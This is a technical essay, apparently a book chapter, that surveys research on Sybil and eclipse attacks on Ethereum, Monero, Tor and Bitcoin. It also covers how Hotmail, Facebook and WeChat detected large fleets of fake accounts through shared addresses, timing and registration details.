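*Low-Resource Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum’s Peer-to-Peer Network* (Marcus, Heilman and Goldberg, 2018) found that Ethereum was much less secure than Bitcoin, although its nodes made more outgoing connections by default (13, compared with Bitcoin's eight) and signed their messages, which Bitcoin nodes did not. An attack on Ethereum needed only two machines with one address each, while the best comparable attacks on Bitcoin needed hundreds of machines, each with its own address.

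The reason was that Ethereum nodes identified one another by public key alone, and one machine could run any number of nodes, each with its own key. Signatures didn't help, because they prove only that a message comes from the holder of a particular key, and one person can hold a thousand keys. The network was relying on an overlay identifier to prevent one person from posing as many, which only a scarce resource could do.

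Marcus and colleagues tried two attacks on their own nodes, which ran geth, the most popular Ethereum program. The simpler one exploited geth's willingness to let all 25 of a node's connections be incoming. When the victim restarted, the attacker's machines connected to it using 1,000 different keys before it had found any peers of its own. The attack worked in 49 of 50 attempts against a node in New York and 43 of 53 against one in Singapore.

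A limit on incoming connections would stop that attack, so the researchers designed another that also took over outgoing connections. Geth picked about half of its outgoing peers from a routing table like KAD's. The table had room for 4,096 entries but stayed mostly empty. Half of all node IDs belonged in one bucket of 16 places, a quarter in the next, and so on, so a node that tried to add all 25,000 nodes in the network could expect to store only 168. Because the rule that assigned IDs to buckets was public, an attacker could use a laptop to generate 272 keys that fitted the victim's buckets in under 15 minutes. The attack succeeded in 34 of 51 attempts against a node online for 33 days, and in 44 of 50 against one online for an hour. Most failures occurred because an honest node connected to the victim first.

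The researchers' main recommendation was to allow each IP address only one key at a time. Geth's developers chose a looser rule. Since version 1.8, released five weeks after the researchers reported the problem, geth has accepted at most two nodes from the same /24 in any bucket and at most ten in the whole table. KAD already had both limits, as well as a cap of one node per address, which geth's developers did not copy. Geth also began to limit incoming connections to about a third of the total, and to look for known peers after a restart before accepting unknown ones into its table.

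Marcus and colleagues thought the new limit was better than nothing but weaker than they had hoped. To fill a table of 168 entries, an attacker would need addresses in at least 17 different /24 ranges. All 17 could belong to the same /16, and one hosting company could supply them. Under Bitcoin's default rule, those 17 ranges would give the attacker only one outgoing connection.

The limit also depends on a table containing plenty of honest entries. In another experiment, Marcus and colleagues set a node's clock forward, which made it reject messages from honest nodes as out of date. Within three days, its long-term list of known nodes shrank from several hundred thousand to about a dozen. Ten Sybils from a single /24 would be a large share of a list that short.

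A Bitcoin node mixes a secret into the calculation that assigns addresses to buckets, so an attacker can't prepare entries for particular buckets. Ethereum uses a public rule to assign nodes to buckets. Marcus and colleagues recommended adding a secret there too, because Ethereum nodes don't search for files and so rarely need the public rule. The developers kept the public rule in case a later version needed such searches.

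### GossipSub's penalty for crowded addresses

Limits such as geth's are all or nothing. Once the table holds ten nodes from a /24, it accepts no more from that range. GossipSub, a protocol for spreading messages through a peer-to-peer network, has a more gradual rule. *SPREAD* (Cardoso, Franco and Rodrigues) describes GossipSub as key infrastructure for Ethereum and similar networks. Each GossipSub node scores its peers, adding points for useful behaviour, such as being the first to deliver a message, and deducting them for bad behaviour, such as sending invalid messages.

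One part of the score depends only on how many peers share an IP address. In the version published by the software company ChainSafe, the penalty for *n* peers at one address is

*P* = *w* × (*n* − *T*)² if *n* > *T*, and 0 otherwise

where *T* is a threshold, 10 by default, and *w* is a negative weight, −5 by default. Five peers at one address are under the threshold, so they lose nothing. With 12 peers the excess is 2, its square is 4, and each of them loses 20 points. With 50 peers the excess is 40, its square is 1,600, and each loses 8,000 points.

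Squaring the excess keeps the penalty small when there are few extra peers at an address and makes it severe when there are many. With an eleventh peer, every peer at the address loses 5 points, and a twelfth raises the deduction to 20. By default, a peer can earn at most 10 points for its behaviour in spreading messages, so good behaviour can offset the first penalty but not the second.

The penalty applies to every peer at the address, honest or not. If an attacker runs 49 Sybils behind the same carrier-grade NAT as one honest user, that user loses 8,000 points too. Operators can exempt specific addresses, such as that of a company known to run many nodes, but they have to know about these in advance.

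An attacker can also avoid the penalty entirely by placing ten nodes at each address. Fifty Sybils then need only five addresses, which may be neighbours in the same /24 because this rule applies to individual addresses, not ranges. As with the four accounts per address in the earlier forum example, sparing small groups of honest users who share an address also spares small groups of Sybils.

### Monero's spy nodes

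Researchers have had to simulate most eclipse attacks or carry them out on their own machines. Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom, has a Sybil problem on its live network. The suspected Sybils are "spy nodes", whose operators seem to be trying to work out which IP address a payment came from. If a spy node is the first to receive a payment, the peer that passed it on is a good guess for the origin, and the guess improves as the operator's share of the network grows.

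*Friend or Foe?* (2025) found that about 14 per cent of the Monero peers it observed behaved abnormally, and estimated that one party controlled at least 1,582 of them. A later crawl by Psarras, described in *Mapping Spy Node Dominance in the Monero P2P Network*, found over 29,000 nodes and contacted more than 16,000. A normal Monero node gives the same random ID when it first makes contact and when it answers a later ping, but over 81 per cent of the contacted nodes gave two different IDs, probably because they were passing traffic on to a machine elsewhere. All the nodes with mismatched IDs were on the network of one company, Spruce Creek Networks.

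The two percentages are not directly comparable, since they come from different periods and different ways of finding nodes. ProbeLab's *Peering into Privacy* explains that the crawler could contact only nodes that accept incoming connections, and most people's nodes sit behind home routers that block them. The 81 per cent is therefore a share of reachable nodes, not of all Monero users. Still, a user's node looking for peers to connect to has mostly spy nodes to choose from unless it filters them.

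To counter spy nodes, the Monero Research Lab recommended that operators block a list of suspected addresses, according to Rucknium in *monerod Ban List Community Communication*. Rucknium also drafted a proposal to change how nodes choose peers, as Monero Observer's *Rucknium completes second milestone for statistical research CCS proposal* (2025) reported. The change, called subnet deduplication, aims to stop an address range with many nodes from being chosen more often than a range with just one. It was released in version 0.18.4.3, which ForkLog's *Monero Unveils Flourine Fermi Update to Counter Spy Nodes* describes as avoiding the large subnets that spy nodes often use. In simulations, subnet deduplication cut connections to spy nodes by 70 per cent for operators who didn't use the block list.

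The block list is more precise, but it depends on recognising spies, and spies can change how they behave. Some of those on rented servers at other hosts have since stopped giving mismatched IDs. That takes only a software update, whereas a spy who wants to look less concentrated has to obtain addresses in more ranges. The operator can also move to another network. Most of the suspected nodes used to be on LionLink. Almost all of those shut down, and a few days later about the same number appeared at Spruce Creek. A list of LionLink's addresses was then useless, but a rule against crowded ranges applied to the new nodes immediately.

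Sometimes neither kind of rule would link the nodes. Zumsande (2025), in *Spy node cluster making many connections*, noticed that a Bitcoin node had lost about 20 of its 120 peers. They had connected from four addresses, five from each, and each address was in a different /16, so an address rule would have counted them as four separate parties. Zumsande concluded that they belonged together because they had all disconnected at the same moment.

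In *Are Unreachable Nodes Truly Safe?*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated what an attacker would need to overcome Monero's current defences, which filter by /24. They concentrated on nodes behind home routers and firewalls, which made up 81 per cent of those they observed. They found that these nodes were vulnerable because they depend entirely on other nodes to tell them about peers, although many people had assumed they were safer since an attacker can't connect to them directly. An attacker with addresses in 1,000 different /24s, plus 20 more, could eclipse them. In an emulated network of 1,200 nodes, the attack isolated established nodes within 27 minutes. On the real network, where the researchers targeted only their own nodes, it isolated newly started ones within 8 seconds.

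A thousand /24 ranges cost far more than the two addresses that once sufficed against Ethereum, but four /16s contain 1,024 of them, and a rule that counted by /16 would treat them all as four participants. The same addresses would also work against any number of victims at once, since the attack spreads false information through the whole network and doesn't have to target anyone in particular. The cost is probably prohibitive for someone who wants to isolate a single user, but it may be very low per victim for someone who wants to watch or disrupt a large part of the network.

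## How Tor finds relays that share an operator

Zumsande linked four Bitcoin addresses because all their connections to one node ended at the same moment. Researchers can look for such coincidences across the whole of Tor, an anonymity network, because a few servers publish a list of its relays every hour.

### Relays and directory authorities

Tor hides which websites people visit by sending their traffic through three volunteer-run servers called relays. The operator of the first relay, the guard, can see the user's IP address, and the operator of the last, the exit, can see the website, but neither can see both. Someone who runs both relays can match the timing of the traffic at the two ends and work out which user is visiting which website. An exit's operator can also alter unencrypted pages without controlling a guard. Each relay can carry only a limited amount of traffic, so an attacker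 who wants to see a large share of Tor's traffic has to run many relays.

The list comes from nine directory authorities, servers run mostly by trusted volunteers. Every hour they vote on which relays are running and publish the result, called the consensus. It had about 7,000 entries in 2016, according to *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (Winter, Ensafi and colleagues, 2016). Tor's software picks relays from this list, so five of the nine authorities can exclude a relay by agreeing to leave it off. KAD and Bitcoin have nothing comparable. In this respect Tor is more like a social media platform, whose owner can see and remove every account. But the authorities don't check who runs each relay, so they are not the kind of authority Douceur had in mind.

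The Tor Project, the non-profit that develops the software, archives the lists for anyone to download. This lets outsiders search for Sybils on Tor, and they have found many of the known groups.

### Limits by address

Tor's directory authorities accept at most eight relays per IPv4 address. The limit, as originally proposed, was meant to make attackers control more addresses. It was two for years, until the Tor Project raised it to four in early 2023 and to eight that June (Koppen, 2023, *8 relays pers IP address are allowed from now*).

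Three groups of honest operators had asked for the change in *Increase the amount of allowed relays per IP address to 8*, a request on the Tor Project's issue tracker. They argued that the old limit stopped only poorly organised attackers. Meanwhile, the price of an IPv4 address had risen from about €6 in 2013 to between €50 and €55. Tor's software makes poor use of modern processors, so operators have to run many relays to keep one server busy. A server with 128 relays would need 64 addresses under the old limit but only 16 under the new one, which lowers the minimum price of the addresses from €3,200 to €800. An attacker running as many relays would save the same amount. Koppen called the higher limit a stopgap until new software, still some years away, was ready. Operators in the forum discussion *New constraint* (Tor at 1AEO, 2025) were still working with a limit of eight relays per address.

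Tor's software also never uses two relays from the same /16 in one route, or from the same /32 in IPv6, according to the Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints*. This stops an attacker from supplying both ends of a route from a single range. Like Bitcoin's /16 rule, it doesn't stop someone who rents servers from one cloud company in several ranges. The Tor Project therefore asks people with more than one relay to declare them as a "family". The software avoids using two members of a family in one route, but malicious operators can leave their relays undeclared.

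The /16 rule may change. *Relaxing Path Restrictions in Arti* (Perry, 2025) proposed loosening the path restrictions in Tor's new software. One problem with such restrictions is that they can help an attacker work out which guard a person uses.

### Four signs of a shared operator

Winter and colleagues looked for Sybils in 72,061 hourly lists of relays from October 2007 to January 2016. They also had nearly 35 million descriptors, in which relays report their own settings. Their program, sybilhunter, used four methods that work even when the Sybils don't have neighbouring addresses.

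The simplest method looks for sudden changes in the number of relays. For each hour it calculates

*α* = (relays on this hour's list but not the last one) / (relays on this hour's list)

and makes a similar calculation for relays that leave. With a threshold of 0.017 and 7,000 relays, about 119 arrivals in an hour would raise an alert. A typical hour has 73 arrivals, many of them relays returning after a break, so an attacker could add roughly 45 without setting it off. Averaging *α* over 12 or 24 hours helps to catch slower growth.

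Another method compares when relays are online. Each relay has a string of entries recording whether it was on or off each hour, or 720 entries for a 30-day month. Sybilhunter calculates the correlation *r* between each pair of strings and treats 1 − *r* as the distance between the two relays. Relays that always come and go together are at distance 0, and relays that are never online at the same time can be as far apart as 2. The program then places similar relays side by side in an image and marks any group of five or more with identical strings. In August 2012 this showed about 100 relays in Russia and Germany that were on for nine hours and off for fifteen each day. Operators can falsify how long a relay has been running in its descriptor, but the hourly lists record whether the authorities could reach it.

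Sybilhunter also counts how often the relay at an address changes its identity key. Frequent changes can be a sign of an attack on Tor's distributed hash table, which helps people find onion services (websites whose addresses Tor hides). Six relays hold each service's record on a given day, and their keys partly determine which six. As in IPFS, an attacker can generate keys until some place its relays among the six. In February 2013, the relays at 88 Amazon addresses each changed keys 24 times, probably as part of an academic study. The method also picks up harmless relays. One, apparently a home router, changed its key 936 times in about five months, presumably because it lost the old key whenever it restarted.

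The last method starts from a relay already known to be bad and ranks all the others by similarity. It writes each relay's settings, such as its name, address, port and software version, as a line of text, and counts how many characters must change to turn one line into another. Winter and colleagues tested it on declared families, and in 66 per cent of cases it put all the other members of the relay's family at the top of the ranking. It never did this for groups of malicious exits, and usually placed only 30 to 60 per cent of the group correctly. The families were an easy test because operators often deliberately give relays in the same family matching names and settings.

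### What the 2016 study found

Winter and colleagues described 20 groups. The largest had 4,615 relays and appeared in December 2014. The authorities began rejecting them within ten hours, before any had been online long enough to join the hash table, where they could have made up almost half of the members. An address rule could also have caught this group, since all its relays were in Google's cloud. Another group, which attackers used to identify visitors to onion services, had most of its relays in two /16s and nearly identical settings, yet it seems to have run from October 2013 until the Tor Project blocked it the following July.

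The study's two suspected botnets were much more scattered. In October 2015, one had relays in 73 countries. Those relays ran Windows, had the nickname "default" and used the same two port numbers, and many went offline at night, as home computers do. A limit on address ranges would not have linked them. The search for that nickname may also have included some unrelated relays.

Sybilhunter missed six of the seven groups that tampered with web pages. Winter and colleagues found those six with another program, exitmap, which visits a decoy website through every exit and checks whether the page comes back altered. Three of the groups redirected visitors to fake Bitcoin sites. Their relays had joined gradually and had few settings in common, and the researchers connected them only because they carried out the same attack.

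The online-time method alone produced about eight alerts a week, and people had to interpret the results because many anomalies had nothing to do with Sybils. In August 2008, for example, 822 relays vanished at once because the list had changed format. In the study's preprint, Winter and colleagues also showed an anomaly from April 2014, when the Tor Project rejected about 1,700 relays because they had not replaced their keys after the Heartbleed security bug. The researchers sorted the anomalies by size and examined the largest by hand, which took minutes for some groups and hours for the botnets. They had no list of true Sybils to check against, so nobody knows how many groups they missed.

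Even convincing evidence that relays were linked didn't settle whether to remove them. The researchers could not work out the purpose of six of the 20 groups. Removing such relays might deprive the network of useful bandwidth, but keeping them might expose users to an attack that nobody had noticed.

### The exit relays of 2020

On 16 March 2020, more than 150 relays joined Tor at once, which set off both the Tor Project's alarm and a separate detector. The authorities removed the relays, but let them back in three days later, after the operator wrote to the Tor Project and declared them as a family. *How Malicious Tor Relays are Exploiting Users in 2020 (Part I)* (nusenu, 2020) reports that the operator declared later relays as several families with different email addresses, as if unrelated people ran them.

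By 22 May the group had over 380 relays and handled almost 24 per cent of the traffic leaving Tor. It stripped encryption from connections to cryptocurrency sites and replaced Bitcoin addresses so that payments went to the attacker. After a removal cut its share to about 4 per cent, it recovered to 22 per cent in less than 30 days, by nusenu's estimate. The investigation began when an anonymous person reported some of the relays, which led nusenu to the rest.

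Most of the group's relays were at OVH, a large hosting company, but that was weak evidence because honest volunteers use it too. The Tor Project's *Tor security advisory* explains that many operators choose the same cheap hosts, so ten new relays might belong to ten new volunteers or to one big one. Some of the group's relays were at an obscure company where nusenu had never seen a relay before, which was stronger evidence.

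The operator came back the next year on a larger scale. The number of exits jumped from about 1,500 to more than 2,500, according to The Record's *Thousands of Tor exit nodes attacked cryptocurrency users over the past year* (2021), and the Tor Project noticed within a day. After over 1,000 relays were removed, the operator still had 4 to 6 per cent of exit capacity. Alarms for sudden growth seem to have limited how fast this operator could expand without getting rid of it.

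### KAX17 and the first of the month

Schneier reported in *Someone Is Running Lots of Tor Relays* that a group known as KAX17 had been adding relays since 2017 and ran about a thousand of them in data centres around the world. Most were guards or middle relays, and none gave contact details. At the group's peak, a Tor user had a 16 per cent chance of getting one of its relays as a guard and a 35 per cent chance of getting one in the middle of a route, according to Security Affairs' *KAX17 threat actor is attempting to deanonymize Tor users*.

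nusenu first noticed a pattern among relays without contact details in 2019, as The Record reported. The Tor Project's own account, *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network* (gk, 2022), describes another clue. In December 2020 its staff saw that dozens of relays had been joining at exactly midnight on the first of each month and then slowly disappearing. They suspected a bug in the code that lets relays hibernate. This was a reasonable guess, because strangers who use the same software can also behave alike.

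In September 2021, Tor Project staff noticed a batch of relays that seemed to share an operator but declared no family and gave no contact details. The authorities rejected them, but similar relays kept appearing. A tip from an anonymous user at the end of October led to the breakthrough. The Tor Project then removed roughly 600 relays, as Koppen (2021) told operators in *Recent rejection of relays*. Once staff were watching KAX17 closely, the monthly spikes and the flood of new relays both stopped, and staff concluded that KAX17's operator had probably been behind both. Nobody has established who the operator was or what they wanted.

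gk blamed the delay on neglected monitoring tools, a lack of trust between staff and volunteers, and above all an organisation that wasn't set up for the work. The evidence had been sitting in public records for months.

Shared habits can therefore link relays whose addresses have nothing in common. These habits arise because it is much easier to set up, update and restart hundreds of servers together than one at a time. Winter and colleagues point out that an operator can avoid most of their methods by managing each relay separately, which takes more time and effort. Automation can probably reduce that effort more easily than it can lower the price of an address, since timing is as easy to vary here as it was in the Telegram experiment. Detection is harder to avoid on Tor in one respect, because its records go back years and a single careless restart can link relays that had looked unrelated.

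### Present practice

The Tor Project now finds malicious relays through automatic scans for tampering, investigations by its network health team and reports from volunteers, according to its page *Mitigating Malicious Relays*. Staff usually contact an operator before proposing a removal, since many undeclared families are honest mistakes. According to *Guidelines and processes for our bad relay work*, they recommend rejecting the relays if the operator doesn't reply or the relays look malicious, and the authorities make the decision.

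Tor keeps some of its criteria secret. When an operator asked what certain rejected relays had done wrong, Georg Koppen declined to give details because of the "ongoing arms race". Winter and colleagues had recommended publishing the methods but hiding the thresholds. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also makes it hard for an honest operator to contest a mistake.

Some proposals would limit the damage from groups nobody detects. In 2020 the Tor Project was considering a cap on the share of traffic through relays whose operators it doesn't know. nusenu suggested sending a letter to verify the postal address of any new operator with more than 0.5 per cent of guard or exit capacity, which at the time would have meant six letters. Roger Dingledine (2020), one of Tor's founders, wanted a network of operators who know one another, because such relationships are "costly to do but also costly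 to attack".

Known operators already face limits of 20 per cent of exit capacity and 10 per cent of the whole network, according to the participants in *New constraint*. One of them complained that a further limit of about 360 relays per family would hinder honest operators without stopping malicious ones, who don't declare their families. Honest operators may also spread their relays as widely as an attacker would. In May 2026, 1AEO's *Families by unique AS count* (2026) listed one declared family with 40 relays across 30 autonomous systems.

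## Linking accounts by shared addresses at Hotmail, Facebook and WeChat

Tor's hourly lists cover a few thousand relays, while a large email service or social network records the address and time of every login by hundreds of millions of accounts. Between 2007 and 2017, before language models could write convincing posts, researchers used records like these to find millions of fake accounts at Hotmail, Facebook and WeChat.

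The caps in KAD and Bitcoin turn away extra participants from the same address or range. Hotmail, Facebook and WeChat instead let most accounts in and later looked for groups that had too much in common. One shared address proves little, because flatmates share one, but two strangers are unlikely to share a home connection, then an office connection with another provider, and then a third somewhere else.

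### Six accounts and four addresses

Suppose a service has six accounts, A to F, that have logged in from four addresses, P to S, each on a different provider's network. Accounts A to D belong to a spammer who controls hijacked computers at P, Q and R. Account E belongs to the unsuspecting owner of the computer at P, who also logs in from work, at S. Account F belongs to a colleague of E's owner.

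| Account | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| C | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| D | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| E | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| F | | | | ✓ |

To turn this into a graph, we link any two accounts that have used the same address and weight the link by the number of addresses they share. The links between A and B (which share P and Q), B and C (Q and R), and B and D (P and R) have weight 2. The other seven links have weight 1.

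If every link counts, all six accounts form a single group, because E connects F to the spammer's accounts. If we keep only links with a weight of at least 2, three remain: A–B, B–C and B–D. The group is now A, B, C and D, which is exactly the spammer's fleet. A and C share only one address, but they stay in the same group because each has a strong link to B. With a threshold of 3, no links remain, so there is no group.

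This works only because the spammer moved accounts between computers. With one more computer, the spammer could have kept each of the four accounts at its own address, and no links would have joined them.

### Hotmail: accounts that move between the same networks

In the summer of 2007, spammers began using botnets to open millions of accounts at free email services. Hotmail limited how many messages an account could send in a day, so spammers wanted as many accounts as possible. The spam came from Hotmail's own servers, which made it hard for other providers to block, and each account sent too little to stand out. In *BotGraph*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009) described a system that looked for groups of these accounts. They tested it on Hotmail's records for June 2007 and January 2008, in which a month of logins covered more than 500 million users.

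The first part of BotGraph looks for bursts of new accounts. It predicts each day's sign-ups at an address from a weighted average of earlier days, and raises an alarm if the actual number meets two conditions. It must be more than four times the prediction, and it must exceed the prediction by more than twice the daily number of sign-ups that 99 per cent of addresses stay below. The first condition guards against false alarms at busy shared addresses, where sign-ups are numerous but steady. This part alone found 21.2 million suspicious accounts over the two months.

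A spammer who can't open accounts so freely has to reuse the ones that remain. On an average day, the spammers' accounts outnumbered their hijacked computers by about 50 to 1, so many accounts had to log in from the same machine. The machines were also unreliable, because owners switched them off or removed the infection, and an account tied to one machine couldn't be used while it was offline. Spammers therefore moved accounts between machines, and the accounts came to share several addresses.

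The second part of BotGraph builds a graph like the one above, but it links two accounts only if they used the same address on the same day, and it weights the link by the number of autonomous systems in which this happened. If P and Q in the example belonged to one provider, the link between A and B would fall to 1 and A would drop out of the group. But counting systems rather than addresses also keeps the link between two flatmates at 1, even if their provider gives them a new address every few days.

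Zhao and colleagues used random graph theory to explain why a fleet shows up as one large group. If each pair among *n* accounts has the same chance *p* of being linked, an account has about

*d* = *np*

links on average. When *d* is below 1, even the largest group is tiny. When *d* is above 1, a single group almost certainly takes in a large share of all the accounts. With 10,000 accounts, an average of half a link leaves groups of a few dozen at most, but an average of two links puts about 80 per cent of the accounts in one group. Accounts in a fleet share enough addresses to be above this point, while normal users in Hotmail's data rarely formed groups of more than 100.

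The best threshold depends on how the spammer assigns accounts to machines. In simulations with 10,000 accounts and 500 machines, the large group appeared at a threshold of 3 under two assignment strategies but only at 2 under a third. BotGraph therefore starts at 2, keeps each group with more than 100 members, raises the threshold by one within that group, and repeats. This procedure can also separate two fleets that happen to share some machines.

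Some honest users also form groups, such as people whose phones roam between networks. To remove these, BotGraph keeps a group only if at least 80 per cent of its members sent more than three emails a day. Fewer than 10 per cent of Hotmail accounts sent that many.

The graph found 2.66 million accounts in 13 groups in June 2007, and 8.68 million in 40 groups in January 2008. Counting each account only once, the graph and the sign-up alarms together found over 26 million. To check how many accounts the graph missed, Zhao and colleagues compared its results with accounts that other email providers had reported for spam. The graph had found 77 per cent of the reported accounts in June and 86 per cent in January. But the check included only reported accounts that had logged in from at least two autonomous systems. BotGraph discards all other accounts before it builds the graph, which cuts the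 number of users to compare from over 500 million to about 70 million.

The June groups used 2.69 million addresses, slightly more than their number of accounts. Some of these addresses must have belonged to the same computers, since home connections often change address. Having as many addresses as accounts didn't hide these fleets, because different accounts used the same addresses at different times. To avoid being linked in the graph, a spammer would have had to keep the accounts from sharing addresses for the whole month.

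Nobody had a list of which accounts were honest, so Zhao and colleagues estimated indirectly how many had been wrongly flagged. Almost every group in the January data had usernames made from a single template, such as a fixed-length string of letters and digits. Only 0.44 per cent of accounts broke their group's pattern, and the researchers treated those as mistakes. They made a second estimate from the dates when accounts were opened. The attack began in mid-2007, so accounts from before that year were probably honest, and these made up 0.08 per cent of the accounts flagged. Since 59.1 per cent of all users had joined before 2007, this suggested an error rate of about 0.08/0.591, or 0.13 per cent.

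They reported the higher figure, which is the share of flagged accounts that were honest. At that rate, about 115,000 of the 26 million flagged accounts would belong to honest people. The estimate also relied on the spammers' carelessness with names. If an operator used a language model to give each account a believable name, investigators would have no template to check against, although the graph would be unchanged.

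### Facebook and Instagram: the same place at the same time

A shared address was weaker evidence at Facebook, where some addresses had more than 100,000 users in a day. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that also uses timing. It looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing from the same address at about the same time. For example, one group of 450 accounts, which Facebook had already caught, used a handful of addresses to upload photos advertising diet pills, and switched between those addresses over a week. Uploads from 450 ordinary accounts were scattered across the week and came from a much wider range of addresses.

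SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and a "constraint", which is something the attacker has little of or can't freely choose. For logins and photo uploads, the constraint is the IP address. For page likes, app installations and Instagram follows, it is the target. Someone who has paid for 10,000 followers wants them all on one account, usually by a deadline, so the seller can't spread the work over many targets even if it uses many addresses.

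Two actions match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions:

similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose one account uploads 10 photos from an address in a week and another uploads 12 from the same address, with 8 matches. Their similarity is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8), or 0.57. SynchroTrap links pairs whose similarity is above a threshold and finds the groups as in the six-account example. It then drops groups of fewer than 200 accounts, because Facebook's security staff had found that almost all accounts in larger groups were malicious.

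In August 2013 SynchroTrap detected more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Its IP-based parts detected 564,000 of them through logins and 120,000 through photo uploads. Facebook's other methods had caught only about 12,000 of the accounts detected through logins, perhaps because those methods mostly looked for sudden changes in activity.

Facebook's security staff checked random samples by hand. They confirmed as malicious every sampled account from logins, photo uploads and app installations, 99.7 per cent of those from Instagram follows and 99.0 per cent of those from page likes. Cao and colleagues don't give the sample sizes, but staff may have classified as few as 14 accounts for app installations. The malicious accounts there fall into four categories with shares of 42.9, 28.6, 21.4 and 7.1 per cent, which match 6, 4, 3 and 1 out of 14. With a sample that small, a perfect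 score could occur even if the true precision were about 80 per cent. The samples for likes and follows must have been larger, since a score of 99.7 per cent requires several hundred accounts.

The same four categories show that coordinated accounts aren't necessarily fake, since only 28.6 per cent were. Attackers had taken over most of the rest with malware or by tricking the owners. To allow for this, Facebook gave suspicious accounts a test such as a CAPTCHA, and cancelled only actions that matched those of other accounts in the group. Some accounts passed the test and resumed their activity, and SynchroTrap caught between 5 and 15 per cent of them twice.

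Cao and colleagues also tried to prove that SynchroTrap limits an attacker who has unlimited accounts but must share an address between them. To avoid detection, no two accounts can be active in nearly the same set of hours. If the period under study has *w* time windows, they calculate that the number of accounts at one address must be below

*w*! / (⌊*w*/2⌋! ⌈*w*/2⌉!)

With four windows, the limit is 6. But in the paper's example, a week divided into hours, *w* is 168 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹. Facebook kept its settings secret, but if they were anything like these, the proof offers no protection. The paper's economic argument is better. An attacker who spreads actions out needs more addresses or more time. A seller of likes with a deadline can't spare much of either, though someone who wants to shift political opinion over a year is under less pressure.

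BotGraph and SynchroTrap both group accounts whenever a chain of strong links connects them, so a few misleading links can join two unrelated groups. EvilCohort, a 2015 system, starts from the same kind of graph of accounts and IP addresses but looks for communities, meaning sets of accounts with many more links among themselves than to anyone else. The EvilCohort paper reports tests on an email service and four social networks, and emphasises that the system can find accounts controlled by a botnet even if they have posted nothing malicious. This is useful against AI personas, whose individual posts may be harmless.

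### WeChat: comparing accounts on the day they join

All these graphs need accounts to be active for a while, and fake accounts can do harm in that time. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) presents Ianus, a system that compares accounts using only their registration details. WeChat, China's largest social network, ran Ianus every day on that day's new accounts. It flagged about 40 per cent of them. WeChat's security team checked flagged accounts manually and found that, on average, more than 96 per cent were fake.

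Several of the same researchers later built a related system that needs no labelled examples. *Study of Wechat Sybil Detection* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) explains in detail how it scores a pair of accounts. The researchers first looked at what fake registrations in WeChat's 2017 data had in common. Fake accounts often came in groups of more than 50 from the same /24 address range, which honest accounts rarely did. They also tended to share devices, Wi-Fi routers and phone numbers that were identical except for the last four digits, presumably because their operators bought SIM cards in bulk. For 65 per cent of fake accounts, the IP address and phone number indicated different locations. About 2,000 accounts came from one outdated version of Android, and 96.5 per cent of those were fake.

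The system gives each pair of accounts points for what they share. Sharing a /24 adds 1 point, and sharing the exact address adds another 0.5. A shared phone prefix adds 1, a shared Wi-Fi router 1.5 and a shared device 2. Pairs also get points for the same software, a similar style of nickname, and the same suspicious feature, such as an outdated version of the app. The researchers chose these point values by trial and error on one day's registrations. The system links two accounts if their total is above 3.5.

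Two accounts opened on one phone (2 points), with the same operating system and app version (0.5 each) and similar nicknames (1), score 4. The system links them even if they registered from opposite ends of the country. A fleet that runs on shared phones therefore cannot hide just by using separate addresses.

But honest people can reach the threshold too. Two relatives who join over the same home Wi-Fi on the same day get 1.5 points for the address and its range, and 1.5 for the router. If their phone prefixes differ, they get another 0.5, because the system treats one address with two phone prefixes as an anomaly. Having the same version of the app adds 0.5, for a total of 4.

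A final step is supposed to clear such people. It adds up the weights of an account's links, takes the tanh of the sum, and flags the account only if the result is above 0.75. As published, this step can't clear anyone who has a link, because every link weighs more than 3.5 and tanh(3.5) is 0.998. Either WeChat's version worked differently or the step had no effect.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 10.4 million registrations from a week in October 2017, of which WeChat had labelled 5 million as fake. The labels came from users' reports, sample checks by staff and detectors that studied the accounts' later behaviour. The system found between 50 and 60 per cent of the fakes, and about 96 per cent of the accounts it flagged were fake. The test week included the day that the researchers had used to choose the weights, so November was a fairer test. In that test, the system found about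 70 per cent of the fakes, and about 92 per cent of the accounts it flagged were fake. WeChat estimated from users' appeals and staff checks that 90 to 95 per cent of the accounts flagged in daily use were fake.

Those precision figures are high largely because almost half of WeChat's new accounts were fake. If the system found 60 per cent of the October fakes, it correctly flagged 3 million accounts and wrongly flagged about 125,000, or 2.3 per cent of honest new accounts. On a platform where only 5 per cent of new accounts were fake, the same error rates would produce 30,000 correct flags and 22,000 wrong ones per million registrations, and precision would fall from 96 to 58 per cent.

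Yang and colleagues also tested rules that each used a single clue. Flagging every account at an address with more than 500 registrations was clearly less precise than the full system, as were rules based only on devices or phone prefixes. Address data seems more useful as one of several weak clues than as the basis for any single cap.

### When the accounts no longer share an address

Very little of this depends on what accounts write. BotGraph links accounts through login addresses and then counts emails without reading them. SynchroTrap needs only the time of an action and its address or target. Language models make no difference to those steps. They would slightly weaken the WeChat system, which adds points for nicknames that are similar or random, because natural-looking nicknames would avoid those points. They would weaken the checks that people make afterwards more. Zhao and colleagues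 confirmed their groups partly from matching usernames and emails of similar size, and a fleet with varied text would have neither.

Separate addresses weaken these methods much more. If each account always uses its own address, BotGraph's graph has no links between them, and one new account per address won't set off its sign-up alarm. SynchroTrap finds nothing in logins or photo uploads, and a search for communities has no shared addresses to use. Detection then depends on other things an operator may be short of. A thousand accounts at a thousand addresses still match in SynchroTrap if they all follow the same person within the hour, and still score highly at WeChat if they share a few phones. Outsiders can look for some of this coordination in public posts, but only the platform can see which accounts share devices.

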